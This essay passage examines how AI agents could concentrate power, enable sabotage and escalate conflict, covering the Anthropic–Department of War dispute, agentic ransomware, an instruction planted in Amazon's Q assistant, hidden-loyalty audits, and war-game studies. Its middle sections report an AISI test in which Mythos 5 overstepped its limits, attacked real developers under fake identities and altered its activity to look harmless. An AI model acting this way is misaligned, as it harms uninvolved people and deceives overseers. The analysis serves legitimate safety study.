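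Most of this software processes numbers, while people still handle the conversations. A program can detect that a worker's pace has dropped, but a supervisor has to hear that the worker's child is ill and decide whether that matters. An agent could also do the supervisor's part by asking for an explanation, checking it against the calendar, moving the shift and writing the warning.

In a company with 10,000 workers and one supervisor for every 15, an instruction has to reach about 670 supervisors. If the owner wanted to give the worst shifts to union supporters, many supervisors would have to know, and one of them would probably object or tell a journalist. If an agent assigned the shifts instead, the owner could add a line to its standing instructions that only a few people would see.

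Agents that can do workers' jobs would also weaken strikes, because an employer that can hand the work to agents for a month has much less to fear from a walkout. Employers that use software only to manage people still need them to turn up. Uber drivers, for example, have logged off together to push up fares.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies that supply AI to a government are among those whose cooperation it needs. In 2026, one such company refused part of what a government asked it to do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

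American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

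The department's best argument is that its officials are democratically accountable. They answer to the president, Congress and the courts, whereas voters can't remove a company's chief executive. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that decisions about how to wage war must stay with accountable officials. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. People who want civil servants to refuse a tyrant's orders should take this argument seriously, because the power to refuse also lets unelected people obstruct an elected government.

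The department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department call in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to do that during an operation. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department the company had no objection to that use.

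On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, using two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

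Anthropic had to sue in two courts because of the two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Blocked the federal ban, the contractor boycott and one designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Declined to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
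| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair process. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin thought the government's conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, because it had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos. The evidence also showed that Anthropic couldn't reach or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

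The law before the D.C. Circuit is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. On the point about installed models, the judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department can't use old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

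Both courts can be right about the statutes because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they disagree about the government's motive. The friendly email is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was hostile, but the department plainly also wanted the contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed against the March order, but both sides asked to put that appeal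 on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban and the boycott.

### Can a contract restrain a government?

Anthropic's restrictions relied only on the department's promise to follow them. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so it might never have known if the department had secretly broken them.

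A government can also replace a supplier that refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. If several suppliers compete, one supplier's refusal therefore causes delay and expense but doesn't prevent the use it objected to. The delay can still be substantial, as the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

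The September ruling makes refusal riskier. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that under the court's reading, the law could be used to coerce. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

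The contract did let Anthropic refuse openly, so the government had to state its demand, and the public and two courts could examine its reasons. That is much of what a human official achieves by resigning in protest.

But relying on companies for this would be unwise, because a supplier's leaders can change their minds and may want power themselves. Both sides' arguments are reasons for Congress to act. If only public institutions should limit lawful military use, and the law hasn't caught up with AI, then legislators should decide which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow.

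### Objections to the cooperation argument

A sudden coup by agents is unlikely in the near future because institutions change slowly. Armies take years to buy equipment, and no government is about to replace its police with software. This slowness gives less protection against gradual change, because replacing each clerk or supervisor can look like an ordinary saving, and people may not notice when an office loses the last person who could object. A ruler can also set up a new unit instead of reforming an old one, as many have done with presidential guards.

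Agents are also unreliable. The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to check its work because it sometimes invented results, and many such mistakes could ruin a plot that has only one chance to succeed. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong warned that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control, so a misaligned system might take power for itself. This risk should discourage plotters, but some may ignore it.

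Agents' unreliability protects people less against everyday control, because an employer can let its workers suffer most of the harm from an agent's mistakes. The argument that agents could help a few people control many is therefore more convincing today for workplaces and government offices than for coups.

Rivals will have agents too. Journalists can use them to search public records, unions to compare shift patterns, and opposition parties to draft legal challenges. This helps them resist control, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about exclusive access. But people with equally capable agents can still have unequal power, because the agents have access to different things. A government's agents may control police databases and weapons, and an employer's agent can stop someone's pay, while an opposition party's agent has no such access.

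### Which safeguards would help?

The simplest safeguard is to have agents refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must refuse manifestly illegal ones. If training worked, every copy would refuse, which no human army could guarantee. But a pretext that fooled one copy could fool them all. The people behind a coup would probably describe each step as an emergency measure, and an agent that saw only one step might have no reason to object. Someone would also have to interpret the law for the agents.

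Governments may not want to buy agents that refuse. According to Lawfare, one of the government's complaints about Anthropic was that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting the company's private morality, could endanger troops and civilians. Publishing the rules would answer part of this complaint. A legislature could write a short list of orders that no government agent may carry out, such as detaining legislators or blocking an election count. The department would then know which orders an agent should refuse and could test for those refusals before deployment.

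Shared authority over instructions would require several people to approve important changes to what agents may do. It matters who those people are. Two officers have to act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, but neither has a right to veto a valid order from the president. To restrain a head of state, some of the approvers for military or police agents would have to be people the head of state can't dismiss, perhaps chosen by the legislature or the courts. In a company, elected workers' representatives could approve changes to a scheduling agent's instructions. An army under attack can't wait for a committee, so a government could let commanders direct agents within approved limits and require joint approval only to change the limits.

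Audits for hidden loyalties are technically the hardest of these safeguards. Suppose a hidden loyalty is triggered by a phrase of six words, each chosen at random from a list of 10,000. An auditor who tried a billion phrases every second would need about 30 million years to try all 10²⁴ possibilities. Auditors therefore have to look inside the model and at how the company trained it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The objective was fairly harmless, and someone planning a coup would hide a loyalty more carefully.

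An audit is also of little use if the plotter appoints the auditors or controls the records they see. Outsiders need access to the training data and a tamper-proof log of who changed what. They also need to check that the model a government runs is the one they examined. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one corrupted model can't control everything. This works only if the providers don't share training data or build on the same model, because either could give their models the same hidden loyalty.

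## Could agents carry out sabotage or draw states into conflict?

Sabotage, like a coup, usually needs accomplices, who break into the target's systems, work out what matters there, and destroy it or hold it to ransom. Criminals have already given agents much of this work, with limited damage so far. In a July 2026 test, an agent attacked real people without being told to. No agent is publicly known to have drawn states into conflict, so the evidence on that risk consists of theory, simulations and comparisons with older technology.

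### Sabotage that a person orders

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped with the break-ins, chose which files to take, read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data but didn't lock or delete the victims' own copies.

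In July 2025, someone tried to hijack Amazon's coding assistant, Q, by slipping an instruction into a release telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attack could have affected a great many programmers at once, but Amazon said that the instruction failed because of a syntax error and that no customer lost anything.

An attack in 2026 went further, and the security firm Sysdig calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware, an extortion attack that a language model drives from start to finish. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* that the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and collected credentials. It then reached a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds.

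However, the agent never saved the decryption key, so the attacker couldn't have restored the data even if the victim had paid. Because of this mistake, an attempt at extortion effectively destroyed the data, and a victim without backups would lose it for good. The mistake also worked against the attacker, because victims pay ransoms only if they expect to get their files back.

Somebody who wanted the money set the agent to work, which is easy to miss in headlines about the case saying that no human was at the keyboard. Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to this operator, not to the software. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, the analyst Aaron Walton complains that many second-hand reports overlook this person.

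It is hard to say how common such attacks are. In October 2026, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, but a link to AI could mean anything from an agent running the attack to a chatbot correcting an email's grammar. Such figures warrant caution because, in 2025, researchers at MIT Sloan and a security company withdrew a paper claiming that AI drove about 80% of ransomware attacks, after security experts ridiculed it.

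The known damage from agents is also small compared with the damage people do without them. In 2025, hackers stopped Jaguar Land Rover's car production for about five weeks, costing the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, and nobody has shown that they used an agent. So far, agents seem to have made sabotage cheaper and faster, but not more destructive.

### An agent that attacked real people unprompted

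In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of the 43 runs it took part in.

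Nearly all the worst actions came from a single run. According to Anthropic's later account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub, and decided to get malicious code into a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

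Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted the code to the project and emailed its maintainers while posing as a human. An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in a sandbox and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then created a second identity to vouch for the change. According to AISI, it also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human maintainer rejected the code. The agent was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

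The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI learned of them on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the providers' filters against hacking, which the public can't do. It hadn't told the agents to avoid the internet or to leave strangers alone. The impossible instructions probably pushed Mythos 5 towards extreme methods, much as the unsolvable tasks did in OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain it.

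Anthropic's first reaction was mild, saying in August that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen a model manipulate real people in this way. It judged the overreach slightly less severe than in a separate test, where Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It also said the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

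### What the October replays showed

Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. To find out whether such a belief explained the attack, AISI and Anthropic separately replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing reached the real internet.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works from a summary of its work so far, and the researchers added facts to this summary showing that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25.

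Anthropic's replays suggest that awareness of harm to real people has more effect before an attack starts. In replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic edited the agent's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" keeps the agent going. Anyone deploying an agent would do well to state prohibitions explicitly at the start, because the agent may not draw the right conclusion from the facts later.

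The agent's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which allowed the agent to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks on the basis of convenient conclusions, but lack the information about training to confirm it.

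They also put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges, in which attacking an outside software project was out of scope.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
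| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles. The fall among newer Anthropic models may not show progress, because those models also suspected much more often that the test was about their alignment and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. It stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, and it might act differently if it believed the results were real.

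AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but there is at least one related case. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic calls this a real-world warning sign. The attack was coercion rather than sabotage, and outsiders can't easily tell how far the instructions from the agent's owner encouraged it.

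### Cheaper attacks and doubtful blame

Agents could lead to conflict between states by increasing the number of groups able to attack something important. Suppose that five organisations could disable a country's power grid, and each has a 2% chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 10%. If agents let 100 organisations do it, and each is just as likely to try, the chance rises to 87%. This calculation assumes that the groups act independently, which real groups don't, and most new entrants would be criminals who want money rather than a blackout. But criminals can cause a diplomatic crisis too. When a ransomware gang shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States in 2021, President Biden said that Russia had some responsibility to act, though he had no evidence that its government was involved.

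A government also has to decide whom to blame for an attack, and agents could make this harder. Investigators often recognise attackers by their tools and habits. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects, and one of them uses a certain tool 50 times as often as each of the others. Finding that tool raises the probability that this suspect is responsible from 20% to about 93%. If everyone starts using the same public agent, the suspect might use it only twice as often as each of the others, and finding it would raise the probability to only about 33%.

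Providers' records partly make up for this loss. Anthropic could attribute the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers had used its servers. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves leave no such records with a provider.

The Hugging Face intrusion also shows that an attacker may not know it is responsible, since OpenAI took days to realise that the agents were its own. If agents from a rival's military laboratory had broken into a defence ministry, the rival might have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility, and the ministry would probably have taken the denial for a lie.

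### Retaliation at machine speed

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were offering a book about flies for millions of dollars. Each day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Neither rule looks dangerous on its own, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every day, so it grew nearly elevenfold in ten days and reached $23.7 million before a person stepped in.

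Retaliation can work the same way. If one side answers each attack with *a* times as much force, and the other answers with *b* times as much, then after *k* exchanges the force has grown by

(*ab*)*ᵏ*

The exchange dies out if *ab* is below 1 and escalates if it is above 1. A government that replies slightly harder than it was hit, to discourage another attack, may consider this restraint. People following such a rule would have days to reconsider, whereas agents could go through ten exchanges in a minute.

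Financial markets have dealt with this problem for years. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. An exchange can impose a pause because both sides of a trade use it, but nobody can impose one on two hostile states.

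Governments can still choose to keep people involved in decisions about using force. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement didn't cover cyberattacks. Governments would be more tempted to let agents respond to those, because cyber defences have to work in seconds. Blocking an intruder automatically is much safer than striking back automatically, since a mistaken block mostly harms the defender.

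### Agents that bargain badly

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an agreement that would have left them all better off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for instance by fixing prices. The causes of conflict the paper discusses include private information and the inability to make credible commitments.

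Both come from an older theory of war, best known from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 60%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A therefore expects 50 from a war and B expects 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, so it is puzzling that states ever fight.

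Private information is one explanation for why states fight instead of settling. If state A has a stronger army than state B believes, B will offer too little in negotiations. A can't convince B by announcing its strength, because a weak state would say the same. AI agents could make this worse if they hide information or bluff for their side.

The other reason states may fight is that they cannot commit to a future settlement. Suppose both states expect A to have much better military AI next year, raising its chance of winning to 90%. A will then expect 80 from a war, so B can hope for at most 20 in any later settlement, but B expects 30 from fighting now. A could promise to leave B its present share of 40, but nothing would hold A to the promise next year, so B may attack even though neither side wants a war. The danger comes from the speed of the change in power.

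Agents might help states make credible commitments, because two programs can in principle inspect each other's code, while diplomats can't read each other's minds. But Hammond and colleagues point out that commitment also makes threats more credible. If both sides build agents that can't back down, each hoping the other will yield, they lose the chance to avoid a conflict.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents manage shared resources poorly. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each took 12, the lake would fall to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and be empty in the third. Across this and similar tasks, even the best of the models tested, which are now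 old, kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs.

A newer study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026), found that groups in four simulated settings with shared resources did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This is discouraging for international relations, because rival states are unlikely to agree to share an agent. However, the users weren't governments, and states have treaties and long histories with each other that a short simulation may lack.

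### What happens when models play war games

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model controlled eight nations for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from doing nothing to a full nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, but nuclear strikes were rare. A version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to behave as an assistant escalated most severely. None of these models is still near the frontier, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

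Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, a player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced a move and chose its actual one. The two could differ, so players could bluff.

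At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%). Full-scale strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

These results may not carry over to real states. There were only 21 games, and the deadline effect suggests that the rules shaped the results. The simulation also included accidents that made some actions more severe than the player had chosen. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' design with two simple changes that need no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. If small changes matter this much, a figure like 95% describes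 only how a model behaves in a particular game.

A real leader also has advisers, allies, voters and a family who would die in a nuclear war. No government is known to let a model make such decisions. The more likely danger is that a tired official asks an agent for options and gets a list that favours force. A better test would study officials working with agents. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) came a little closer to this by giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to models and to more than 100 national security experts. The two groups' choices broadly agreed but differed in important details, and the models' choices changed with their instructions.

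The models knew they were playing a game, which is another common objection. That has been less reassuring since the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that real people were part of an exercise. An agent advising a government during a real crisis could make the same mistake.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would disrupt the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would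 try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already in this situation. To make it more stable, they wanted states to spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others verify what their projects were doing.

MAIM addresses the commitment problem. In the example above, B might start a war because A is about to become much stronger. If B could disable A's AI project, it could protect itself without starting a war, and A would have less reason to race.

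Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND objected that such a policy could itself be destabilising. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM it would have to act before any attack, based on an estimate of a rival's progress. Progress in software is hard to see from outside, so a state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A nuclear power whose data centres had been struck would also be under great pressure to respond, and might not believe that the attack would stop there.

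Past cases of sabotage offer some support to both sides. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It didn't start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and expanded its programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Both cases suggest that sabotage delays a programme but encourages the target to hide its work. That is a serious weakness for MAIM, because the threat works only if rivals can see the projects they are supposed to deter. Verification seems the most useful part of the proposal, and states could pursue it without threatening military strikes.

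### When a state answers for an agent

International law has no special rules for AI agents. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Acts of a state's bodies, such as its army or ministries, are attributable to it even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. These rules were written for people, but an agent that an army operates is most naturally treated as the army's equipment. The state would then find it hard to escape responsibility by saying the agent had acted on its own. Whether the act breached an obligation is a separate question, and some obligations depend on what the state intended or knew.

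A private company's acts are attributable to a state only in special cases, for example if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986. It held that the United States wasn't responsible for all the abuses of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them, because it hadn't had effective control of the operations in question. A state must also not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states, so it could be at fault for ignoring a company's dangerous agent even if the agent's acts weren't attributable to it.

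One of the two big incidents of July 2026 involved OpenAI, a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government directed its tests. The other involved AISI, which is part of a British government department. If the maintainers lived abroad, the agent's attempt to plant malicious code in their project was arguably an act of the United Kingdom. It probably didn't breach international law, since it failed and caused no known harm. States also disagree about whether a minor intrusion into foreign computers violates sovereignty, and Britain has said since 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids this. But if the agent had been more successful, the British government could have had to explain its actions.

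Attribution also affects how a victim state may lawfully respond. It may take proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, but if it targets a state that wasn't responsible, it commits a wrongful act itself. It may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and most cyberattacks fall well short of that. These rules give states reason to wait for good evidence, which is hard to reconcile with retaliation at machine speed.

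### Do agents help defenders more?

Optimists reply that the same abilities help defenders. In the final of a US military research competition in August 2025, teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

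The defender has some advantages. It has the source code, can test its software before release, and can fix a flaw once for everybody. Models also used to find flaws more easily than they could exploit them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox flaws it was given into working attacks only twice. But when Anthropic repeated the experiment a few months later with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

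An attacker is often said to need only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. If a program has 20 flaws and the defender's agent finds each with probability 95%, at least one remains 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). But an attacker with a similar agent will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the remaining ones may be less dangerous than the calculation suggests. This helps a defender only if its agent is as good as the attacker's.

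A bigger problem is getting fixes installed. JadePuffer's agent got in through a flaw that had been public since 2025. Better detection wouldn't have helped that victim, who needed to update the software. Agents could do more of the updating, but hospitals and power companies are slow to change systems that must keep running, and some old equipment can't be updated at all.

The case that agents will improve attribution is weaker. Agents can sort evidence quickly, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in, but they reconstructed only what had been done, not who had sent the intruders. That answer came from OpenAI, which had the records of its own tests. Governments that want to avoid blaming the wrong country may therefore benefit more from agreeing on a way to ask each other, and each other's companies, whether an agent is theirs.
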